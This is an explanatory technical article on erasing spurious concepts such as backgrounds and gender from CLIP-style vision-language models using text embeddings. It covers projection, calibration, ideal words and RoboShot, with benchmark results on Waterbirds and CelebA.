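# Erasing concepts from CLIP and similar vision-language models with text

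## What does it mean to erase a concept from CLIP with text?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that turns images and sentences into vectors in a shared space, so a picture of a heron and the sentence "a photo of a heron" get similar vectors. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). People use it to classify and search images, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion use text vectors from models of this type.

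Because CLIP represents pictures and sentences as vectors in the same space, a sentence can be used to pick out a visual concept. The vector for "a photo of a water background" carries some information about how pictures with water in them differ from pictures without. Concept erasure with text uses such vectors to remove a concept from the model, or to stop the model's predictions from depending on it. Researchers usually do this because CLIP's answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the lake behind a bird when the task is to identify the bird.

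### How CLIP compares pictures with sentences

CLIP has an image encoder, which maps a picture to a vector, and a text encoder, which maps a sentence to a vector with the same number of dimensions. Both vectors are called embeddings. The image encoder's architecture and size are called the backbone. For example, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-L/14 is a large vision transformer. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

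Training uses captioned images from the web. From a batch of N image–caption pairs the model computes all N × N cosines, and training pushes up the N cosines of the true pairs and pushes down the other N² − N. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of the i-th image and $y_i$ for that of its caption. Half of the training loss, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

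This half of the loss measures how well each image is matched to its own caption. The other half measures how well each caption is matched to its own image, and the full loss is the average of the two. The temperature τ is learned and ends up at 1/100, which makes small differences in cosine similarity matter a lot. A caption whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times as much weight. The loss doesn't separate the subject of a picture from its surroundings, so if the lake helps to identify the right caption, the embedding will encode the lake as well as the bird.

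To turn CLIP into a classifier, we write a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and embed it. These class prompts give one vector $w_k$ per class, and the classifier assigns an image with embedding $x$ to the class with the largest $x \cdot w_k$. This is a linear classifier, but it is called zero-shot because its weights come from the text encoder rather than from training on the task. Practitioners often average the embeddings of many phrasings to get a steadier vector. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses 40 templates per class, including "a bad photo of a { }".

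With two classes, only the difference between their weights matters. CLIP predicts "waterbird" when $x \cdot (w_{\text{waterbird}} - w_{\text{landbird}})$ is positive, so anything in the picture that moves $x$ along that difference vector can change the prediction, whether or not it is part of the bird.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

A spurious attribute is a feature that is correlated with the label in the data but doesn't define it. Two datasets are used most often to study spurious attributes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labeled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds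 show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often over both. Some of the bird labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version, but most papers use the original.

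*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the second dataset, CelebA. CelebA contains 202,599 real photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 attributes, according to *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024). The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond (papers mostly call the second class "dark"), and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female.

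The label and the spurious attribute together divide each dataset into four groups. For Waterbirds, the table gives the number of images in each group, from *SAGE* (2026), and the accuracy of a zero-shot CLIP model on each group, from *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Test images | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
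| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 94.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 53.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 50.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 92.0% |

The task has two classes, so random guessing would score 50%. CLIP is nearly always right when the background matches the bird, but hardly better than chance when it doesn't.

An average can hide this completely, because it depends on how many images each group contributes. The same four accuracies average 73.5% when weighted by the test counts and 92.1% when weighted by the training counts, because the two weak groups make up only 5% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues use the training weights to undo the artificial balance of their test set, and many later papers seem to do the same. For instance, *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports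 an average of 92.89% and a worst-group accuracy of 36.14% for a CLIP ResNet; under test weights, that combination would require almost perfect accuracy in the other three groups. However, the CLIP averages in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) can be reproduced exactly with test weights. Waterbirds averages from different papers therefore cannot be compared without knowing the weights.

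Worst-group accuracy avoids the difficulty. It is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst,

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\left(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{group } g\right)$$

and it does not depend on the relative sizes of the groups at all. Sagawa and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with standard training on Waterbirds averaged 97.3% but scored 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

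The smallest training group need not have the lowest accuracy, particularly for a zero-shot classifier, which hasn't learned from the training set. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, one CLIP backbone does worst on landbirds over water (34.55%) and another does worst on waterbirds over land (50.93%). Many papers also report the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. The gap is a poor guide on its own because a classifier that guesses at random has a gap of about zero.

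CelebA is imbalanced differently, mainly among people with blond hair. Its training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, while the numbers without blond hair are close to even, at 71,629 women and 66,874 men. The test set has only 180 blond men, so one picture changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Zero-shot CLIP does less badly on CelebA than on Waterbirds. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) used the ViT-L/14 backbone and measured a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% and an average of 87.6% on CelebA, compared with 45.3% and 84.4% on Waterbirds.

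CLIP must have learned these associations from its web data. Chuang and colleagues looked for them in the text embeddings. The prompt for landbirds had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with descriptions of land and 0.66 with descriptions of water, while the prompt for waterbirds had 0.65 and 0.70. Changing the description from land to water therefore raises the waterbird score by 0.14 relative to the landbird score. This suggests an association, though some of the similarity may come only from the word "water" appearing in both "waterbird" and "water background". The CelebA prompts do not have this problem and show the same kind of association. Dark hair is closer to "male" than to "female" (0.83 against 0.78), and blond hair is closer to "female" than to "male" (0.85 against 0.77).

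In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) masked out the bird (or the hair) in each image, embedded what was left, and recorded which class prompt it resembled more. Across 1,500 images, how far the remainder leaned toward a class correlated with how far the whole image did. Some correlation would arise in any sample where particular birds and backgrounds tend to occur together, so the accuracies by group are still better evidence. Wu and Cai also found cases where a background with no visible bird had a high cosine similarity with the wrong class.

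### Three aims under one name

Papers tend to call any remedy for this "debiasing", and the word covers at least three different aims.

In the weakest sense, erasing a concept means making the model's prediction ignore it, which is called suppression. A bird classifier, for example, should give the same answer whether a gull is in front of surf or bamboo. Worst-group accuracy is the natural measure of suppression, but it doesn't measure what the image embedding contains. Editing the two class prompts can stop the background from affecting the choice between them, but this leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so two new prompts can still sort them into land and water scenes.

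Strictly, erasing a concept means that the representation no longer contains it. The usual test is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to tell water backgrounds from land backgrounds using the embeddings, and check whether it does better than chance on images where bird and background are unrelated. Erasure largely implies suppression, at least for linear classifiers, because a bird classifier whose answers still shifted with the background would itself work as a probe. A nonlinear probe may still detect a concept that a linear one misses.

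The remaining aim is to make the model unable to recognise the concept. Given a picture of a lake and the prompts "a photo of a water background" and "a photo of a land background", CLIP would then do no better than chance at choosing between them. Papers on unlearning pursue this aim by retraining a model to lose chosen content and keep the rest. Achieving it does not guarantee either of the other aims. If an edit changes the text embedding of "water" so that it no longer matches pictures of water, the image embedding still contains information about the lake, which may still make CLIP more likely to label a gull "waterbird".

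Which aim is right depends on the user. A field guide app needs only the first. Someone who shares face embeddings and does not want them to reveal gender needs the second, and a good worst-group score would not show that gender is hidden. The same result can be a success under one aim and damage under another. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* alters CLIP's image encoder to make it insensitive to backgrounds, then tests bird classification and scene recognition separately. Any loss of scene recognition is a side effect for a bird classifier, but it would be the purpose of unlearning. Chuang and colleagues use "debiasing" for another goal in their work on image generators, where they want to balance men and women in the output and say that they do not want to eliminate the information.

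### Where text can intervene

The simplest place to erase a concept is in the class prompts, whose embeddings one edits before using them as classifier weights. One can instead use text to find a direction and edit the image embeddings along it, either by projection, which removes the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace, or by translation, which shifts the vector by a fixed amount. A concept dictionary rewrites an image embedding as a weighted list of named concepts, from which a user can delete the unwanted ones. Inside the image encoder, text descriptions can help locate the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between regions of the picture) or the weights that carry a concept, which one then switches off or changes. A training loss can also use sentences to specify what the retrained model should stop representing or using.

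All of these methods are appealing because sentences take little work to produce. The training method of Sagawa and colleagues requires the label and group of every training image, which for Waterbirds means 4,795 background annotations in addition to the bird labels. Chuang and colleagues describe the same backgrounds in eight sentences, such as "This is a picture of a forest." *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses five sentences for land and five for water, generated with the language model GPT-4.

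Erasing a concept with text still requires someone to know beforehand that the background is the problem and to describe it in words. Wu and Cai make this their main objection to earlier methods that work without retraining. Labelled images are also needed to check whether the edit worked, since worst-group accuracy cannot be computed without group labels.

### The precedent in word embeddings

The idea is older than CLIP. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied embeddings of single words learned from Google News articles. In these embeddings, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". It is also roughly the same as the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker", which reflects a gender stereotype.

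They took ten pairs such as she–he and daughter–son, computed the difference within each pair, and found that a single direction $g$ accounted for most of the variance among the ten. This is a concept direction, a vector along which embeddings vary when the concept varies. For a word with embedding $w$ that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the component along $g$ and rescaled the result to length one:

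$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

A further step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word lay equally far from both.

Researchers disagreed from the start about how much gender to remove from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues left it in words that are gendered by definition, because they wanted "queen" to stay female. They note that Schmidt had independently proposed removing it from the embedding altogether.

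Chuang and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, using sentences instead of word pairs. This is a natural step because the weights of a zero-shot classifier are text embeddings. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found their direction using words and applied it to words, whereas in CLIP a direction found using sentences has to apply to images.

The two kinds of embedding do not occupy the same part of the space. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap and defined it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

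$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

On 5,000 images and their captions, this vector had a length of 0.82 for CLIP, whose embeddings all have length 1.

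## Can a spurious correlation be removed by editing only the text embeddings?

Chuang and colleagues tested the simplest kind of concept erasure with text. They edited the embeddings of the class prompts and left the image embeddings unchanged. In principle this could be enough for suppression, because editing the two class vectors can make the difference between them any vector we like, including one that makes the classification independent of the background. The difficulty is finding the right edit from sentences alone.

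### Projecting out the spurious prompts

The method starts from sentences that describe only the spurious attribute. Of the eight for Waterbirds, four are about land (a land background, a forest, a mountain and a wood) and four about water (a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port). For CelebA there are six, such as "A photo of a man." The embeddings of these spurious prompts form the columns of a matrix $A$, and the projection matrix is

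$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

Multiplying a class vector $w$ by $P_0$ removes its component in the subspace spanned by the spurious prompts' embeddings. First, $A^\top w$ takes the dot product of $w$ with each of these embeddings. The inverse then corrects for overlap between prompts, since "forest" and "wood" have similar embeddings and the formula would otherwise subtract their shared part twice. Multiplying by $A$ turns the result back into a vector in the embedding space, and subtracting that vector from $w$ leaves a vector perpendicular to all eight prompt embeddings. With a single spurious prompt whose embedding has length one, this is the formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues without the rescaling.

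Two dimensions are enough for a toy example. Let the first axis stand for the type of bird (positive for waterbirds) and the second for the background (positive for water). Suppose the class vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for waterbird and (−0.8, −0.6) for landbird, so that each class name brings some background with it. A photograph of a waterbird on land has the embedding (0.5, −0.9). Its waterbird score is

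$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.9) = -0.14$$

and its landbird score is 0.14, so the classifier gets it wrong. If we remove the background axis from the class vectors, they become (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0). The same photograph now scores 0.40 for waterbird and −0.40 for landbird, which is correct. Its embedding is still (0.5, −0.9), so the background remains as easy to read as before.

Because $P_0$ is symmetric, $x \cdot (P_0 w) = (P_0 x) \cdot w$. Projecting the class vectors therefore gives the same scores as projecting the image embeddings, as long as the class vectors are not rescaled afterwards.

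### Why the projection is noisy

The toy example assumes that we know the background axis exactly, but sentences give only an estimate of it. Suppose the embedding of the water prompt is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), perhaps because "water background" shares a word with "waterbird". Removing this direction turns the waterbird vector into (0.224, −0.168) and the landbird vector into its opposite. The classifier still gets the waterbird on land right, with a score of 0.26 for waterbird and −0.26 for landbird. But it now misclassifies a waterbird on water, with embedding (0.5, 0.9), because the waterbird score falls from 0.94 to −0.04 and the landbird score is 0.04. The projection has removed most of the bird component along with the background, and the background component that remains makes water lower the waterbird score.

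Prompts can also miss part of the attribute. The eight Waterbirds prompts leave out bamboo and lakes, which appear in the dataset, but mention mountains and ports. Even a perfect description would help only if a change of background moved image embeddings in the same direction as text embeddings. CLIP's training encourages this match but doesn't guarantee it.

A less obvious problem is that the columns of $A$ are whole embeddings, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used differences between the embeddings of paired words. The embeddings of eight sentences that begin with "This is a" share a lot that is unrelated to backgrounds, and $P_0$ removes that too. This doesn't affect the comparison between classes unless the two class vectors contain different amounts of what is removed. In that case, the edit can push the scores of all images towards the same class, because image embeddings cluster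 in one region of the space and their average is far from zero.

### Calibrating the projection with pairs of prompts

To improve the estimate, Chuang and colleagues use pairs of prompts that describe the same class and differ only in the spurious attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Once gender is gone, both should have the same embedding. For Waterbirds the pairs come from five sentences per class, which put the bird on a land background, on a water background, in the ocean, in the water or in the forest. For CelebA two pairs were enough, one for each hair colour. Number the pairs from 1 to $n$ and write $d_m$ for the difference between the two embeddings in pair $m$. The calibrated matrix minimises

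$$\lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \lVert P d_m \rVert^2$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the original projection. The second penalises any difference that remains within a pair, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Both terms are quadratic in $P$, so setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum directly:

$$P^* = P_0\left(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} d_m d_m^\top\right)^{-1}$$

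Computing this takes one matrix inversion, with no training and no images.

The singular value decomposition shows what the inverse does. Collect the differences $d_m$ as the columns of a matrix $Z_{\text{diff}}$ and write it as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns $u_k$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how strongly the pairs differ along $u_k$. The inverse multiplies the component of a text embedding along $u_k$ by

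$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda'\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \lambda' = \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

and leaves alone any direction in which the pairs don't differ. Suppose that the two sentences in each CelebA pair have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and that both differences point the same way. Each difference then has a squared length of 0.2, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.4. With the value Chuang and colleagues use by default, $\lambda = 1000$, the factor is 1/201, which all but deletes the direction. A direction with $\sigma^2 = 0.002$ would keep half its size. Calibration is in effect a second, softer projection.

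Its directions should be cleaner than those in $A$, because subtracting one sentence of a pair from the other cancels most of what they share. In the toy example, the difference between "waterbird on water" and "waterbird on land" would lie exactly along the background axis. Calibration helps where $P_0$ has removed too little, but it can't restore what $P_0$ wrongly removes, because the formula applies $P_0$ after the inverse. With the tilted water prompt, the calibrated classifier would still get the waterbird on water wrong.

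Equivalently, we can look for the vector closest to the original class embedding that has nearly the same dot product with both sentences in each pair, so that "a photo of a doctor" is about as close to the male doctor as to the female one. Applying $P_0$ to that vector gives the same class vector as $P^*$. Chuang and colleagues move the neutral prompt, whereas a similar step for word embeddings by Bolukbasi and colleagues moved the pair.

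### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Each table cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. The last row is Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter, a small network trained on labelled images to pull embeddings of the same class together. It has the best worst-group accuracy of the trained methods that Chuang and colleagues list.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
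|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 39.6 / 77.3 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 75.9 / 82.3 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Projection | 48.1 / 83.6 | uncertain | 61.4 / 86.4 | 71.1 / 87.0 |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0 / 78.7 | 68.8 / 84.5 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

The Waterbirds entry for ViT-L/14 is uncertain because Chuang and colleagues print the same three numbers (61.4% worst-group, 86.4% average and a gap of 25.0 points) for the ResNet-50 on CelebA, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The CelebA numbers appear again in a separate experiment, so the Waterbirds entry is more likely to be the mistake. Wu and Cai give the same Waterbirds figures, but they probably copied them, since every row their comparison shares with that of Chuang and colleagues is identical.

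With the ResNet-50, projection alone raises worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points on Waterbirds but lowers it by 14.5 on CelebA, where average accuracy rises from 82.3% to 86.4%. A general shift towards the answer "dark hair" could explain both CelebA changes. About 85% of the people in the training set don't have blond hair, and if the test set is similar, answering "dark" more often would raise the average and lower accuracy for blond men. This is only a guess, since Chuang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of each group.

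Calibration makes the method work on both datasets. The ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reaches 74.0%, although the model loses some of the average accuracy it had gained from projection. The improvements on CelebA are much smaller, at 6.3 points for the ResNet-50 and 3.3 for ViT-L/14.

Chuang and colleagues describe text editing's gap between average and worst-group accuracy as comparable to the contrastive adapter's or even smaller. It is smaller in only one of four cases, the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds (4.7 points against 5.7), and there the adapter is about ten points more accurate both on average and in the worst group. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the adapter's worst-group accuracy is 18 points higher. However, text editing needs no labels, and a method that uses them can still do worse. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the ResNet-50's Waterbirds embeddings averaged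 93.5% accuracy but scored 7.9% in its worst group.

Further experiments with the ResNet-50 show which parts of the method matter:

- Calibration without the projection reaches 81.6% in the worst group on CelebA, nearly as good as the full method, but only 55.6% on Waterbirds. Chuang and colleagues think this is because gender is easier to describe in prompts than a background.
- Leaving the class names out of the pairs, so that they read "a photo of a [spurious attribute]", lowers worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA, which is far below unedited CLIP. The direction for gender seems to depend on the rest of the sentence.
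- The exact value of $\lambda$ matters little. Raising it from 200 to 1000 moved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.8% to 74.0%, and the average from 80.8% to 78.7%.

These accuracies don't measure side effects. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) report in *WRING Out The Bias* that projection can amplify biases other than the one it targets. Later methods mostly change where the projection comes from or when it is applied. In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) have a language model write scene descriptions that contain spurious correlations, then learn a projection from them. *BioPro* (2025) finds a gender subspace from pairs of embeddings and adjusts the projection's strength to how much gender each sample expresses.

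### Searching for and generating images

An edited text embedding can also serve as a search query. Chuang and colleagues searched FairFace, a dataset of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age, with ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person". They measured how uneven the top 1,000 results were with

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{a}\ \log\frac{r_{a,k}}{1/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $r_{a,k}$ is the share of the top $k$ results with attribute value $a$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible values. A score of zero means that all values are equally common.

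Unedited CLIP had a gender skew of 0.206 with either backbone, which corresponds to about 61% of the results showing the same gender. Calibrated projection halved the skew to 0.102 (about 55%) with ViT-B/32 but only reduced it to 0.200 with ViT-L/14. Projection without calibration raised the ViT-L/14 skew to 0.349 (about 71%). Racial skew fell more, from 0.768 to 0.461 with ViT-L/14, so the most over-represented group went from about 2.2 times its even share to about 1.6 times.

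With Stable Diffusion, one can edit the prompt's CLIP embedding before generation starts. Chuang and colleagues wanted balanced images, so they left out $P_0$ and kept only the step that makes a prompt equally close to "male" and "female". The images were still unbalanced because Stable Diffusion has its own biases from different training data. To get as many female doctors as male ones, the prompt's embedding has to be slightly closer to "female".

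They found by trial how far to shift the embedding. In each round, they generated a batch of images, used zero-shot CLIP to count the men and women, and adjusted a weight on each side of the pair to push the embedding away from whichever gender was over-represented. This usually took fewer than 20 rounds.

For five professions tuned one at a time, human annotators found that the difference between the shares of men and women fell from 0.641 to 0.166, or roughly from an 82–18 split to 58–42. The race difference fell from 0.466 to 0.252 by CLIP's counts, but hardly changed by the annotators' counts, going from 0.704 to 0.664. The annotators' counts are more reliable here because the method was optimising CLIP's. Chuang and colleagues also tried a single set of averaged weights on ten new professions. By the annotators' counts, the gender difference fell from 0.675 to 0.452, while the race difference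 grew from 0.620 to 0.738. Some professions did not improve at all. For "carpenter", neither the original nor the edited model produced any women.

*Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses subtraction to keep a concept out of generated pictures. It replaces the embedding $e$ of the user's prompt with $e - \hat\rho\,(e_{\text{erase}} - e_{\text{n}})$, where $e_{\text{erase}}$ is the embedding of the concept and $e_{\text{n}}$ is that of an empty prompt. The factor $\hat\rho$, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of whether the prompt contains the concept, based on a cosine similarity, so unrelated prompts stay almost unchanged. To erase several concepts at once, the method embeds their names as one comma-separated phrase, because subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove the idea of a bird twice. The generator sometimes draws the concept anyway, so an optional detector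 checks the picture and triggers a stronger subtraction. The paper reports that explicit content fell to a single instance in its tests. Someone who bypasses the edit can still get the generator to draw the concept, because its weights are unchanged. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the generator's weights instead.

### Subtracting, averaging and naming the background

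In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) applied subtraction to class prompts. They used the a-Pascal dataset, whose images belong to 20 classes and have human labels for 64 concepts such as "wing" and "shiny". They measured how often each concept appeared in the images CLIP assigned to each class. Many of the images CLIP classified as bottles contained heads, ears and torsos, presumably because there were also people in them.

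They found ten class prompts that put too much weight on a total of 13 irrelevant concepts, and subtracted 0.1 times each concept's embedding from the class embedding. They chose 0.1 by trial and error on the training images. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.680 to 0.704. Part of this small gain may be unrelated to the concepts, because the dot product between an image and a sentence is usually positive in CLIP, so subtracting any text embedding from a class lowers its score on nearly every image. Finding the irrelevant concepts requires labelled images, though Feng and colleagues show that an image-captioning model can supply the labels with about 80% accuracy.

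Another approach is to average over backgrounds. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) argues that the embedding of a phrase is often close to a sum of vectors for its parts. For a bird $y$ on a background $a$,

$$z(y, a) \approx u_0 + u_y + v_a$$

where $u_0$ is common to all the phrases and the background vectors $v_a$ add up to zero. The vectors for the parts are called "ideal words", though they are not the embeddings of any actual words. One obtains them by averaging the embeddings of longer phrases. The average of "a waterbird on land" and "a waterbird on water", for instance, is $u_0 + u_{\text{waterbird}}$, because the background vectors cancel.

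Averaging helps if the stated background replaces the one "waterbird" already implies. The two phrases in the toy example would then be something like (0.8, −b) and (0.8, b). If the text encoder just added the stated background to the implied one, the phrases would be (0.8, 0.6 − b) and (0.8, 0.6 + b), and their average would still be the old class vector, (0.8, 0.6).

The results also depend on the choice of words. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) averages over prompts that name each background. It reports that keywords such as "ocean" improved both worst-group and average accuracy, while group names like "water" helped less and badly chosen keywords such as "bird" lowered worst-group accuracy.

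PerceptionCLIP uses the background instead of removing it. It first infers the image's context, such as a land background, and then classifies the object given that context. In effect, it compares "a waterbird on land" with "a landbird on land". Both prompts name the same background, so the background should add about the same amount to each score.

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* compares these methods on three backbones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

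| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 69.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 55.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| Ideal words | 60.3 | 64.2 | 39.9 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 65.7 |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.8 | 54.1 | 48.2 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |

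All three methods help on Waterbirds with every backbone, but none is consistently the best. The gains from ideal words suggest that a stated background at least partly replaces the implied one. Adding backgrounds to the class prompts without averaging or inferring the context first is much less reliable. With ViT-L/14, it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 10.4%.

On CelebA with ViT-B/32, all three edits slightly lower worst-group accuracy. With ResNet-50, calibrated projection gives no gain on CelebA, where Chuang and colleagues found a gain of 6.3 points, and a gain of 25 points on Waterbirds, where they found 34. Differences in prompt wording may explain some of this. Before any edit, ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 31.9% here, with the prompt "a photo of a waterbird", and 45.3% in the earlier paper, which used "This is a picture of a waterbird."

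More elaborate text edits don't necessarily do better. BendVLM computes a separate edit for each image and uses reference images to balance the result. In Wu and Cai's comparison with ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 64.3% on Waterbirds, below calibrated projection, and 70.9% on CelebA, below unedited CLIP.

*Density-Aware Translation* also includes two harder datasets, where text edits achieve little. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, classified with a medical version of CLIP, calibrated projection left worst-group accuracy at 44.8% and lowered the average from 61.8% to 51.7%. Ideal words lowered worst-group accuracy to 23.5%. PerceptionCLIP raised it to 48.8% but lowered the average by about five points. On FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 classes, calibrated projection raised worst-group accuracy from 18.1% to 19.5%, while ideal words lowered it to 11.1% and PerceptionCLIP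 to 12.6%.

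## Can text descriptions be used to clean the image embeddings?

Editing the class prompts doesn't change the image embeddings, so anyone who uses them to search a photo library or train another classifier is still using embeddings that encode the background along with the bird. To change the embeddings themselves, one can use sentences to find a direction and then remove it from the image embeddings. Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at this in *CLIP-Lite*. They trained CLIP-Lite, a model of the same kind as CLIP, on 118,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset.

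They removed gender, which they considered easier to describe in a sentence than to capture in example pictures. They put word pairs such as "man" and "woman" into templates such as "I am a [word]" and embedded the sentences. Principal component analysis of these embeddings gave them a subspace that captured most of the variation in gender, which they then projected out of the image embeddings.

A test of the edit compared photographs of men and of women with ten male and ten female sentences, averaging the scores of the ten best matches for each sentence. Before the edit, photographs of men scored 0.085 with the male sentences and 0.042 with the female ones. Afterwards they scored 0.069 and 0.068. Photographs of women scored 0.057 with the male sentences and 0.089 with the female ones before the edit, and 0.067 and 0.062 afterwards.

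This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test sentences came from the same set that defined the subspace. An edited embedding has no component in that subspace, so a male sentence and its female counterpart will score almost the same with any picture. Photographs of men and women may still differ in directions that the sentences don't capture, and a classifier trained on the edited embeddings could use those differences.

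### RoboShot: asking a language model what to remove

Shrivastava and colleagues chose the concept and the sentences themselves. RoboShot, introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), has a language model choose both. It prompts ChatGPT for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, which might produce "water background" and "land background". A second prompt requests the true visual differences and might produce "short beak" and "long beak".

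Each pair of answers gives a direction, namely the difference between the two text embeddings scaled to length one. RoboShot makes the harmful directions perpendicular to each other, and does the same with the helpful ones. It then projects every harmful direction out of the image embedding and amplifies every helpful direction $u$:

$$x \leftarrow x + (x \cdot u)\,u$$

After each removal, it rescales $x$ to length one. If the directions contained only the intended concepts, it would remove the harmful ones completely and double the helpful ones. Adila and colleagues show that when the directions are noisy, the amount of harmful concept that remains has an upper bound proportional to the variance of the noise.

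With the ViT-B/32 backbone, Adila and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 54.4% on Waterbirds and from 72.7% to 80.5% on CelebA, and average accuracy rose slightly on both. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.3% to 45.2%, but average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.9%. On chest X-rays, which they classified with the medical model BiomedCLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.6%.

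Most of the improvement comes from removal. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for each half of the method, including for ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP.

| Dataset and model | Unedited | Removal only | Amplification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 54.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 35.8 | 29.8 | 45.2 |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3 | 41.6 | 56.4 | 41.0 |
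| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 82.6 |
| Chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 28.9 | 41.8 | 21.8 | 41.6 |

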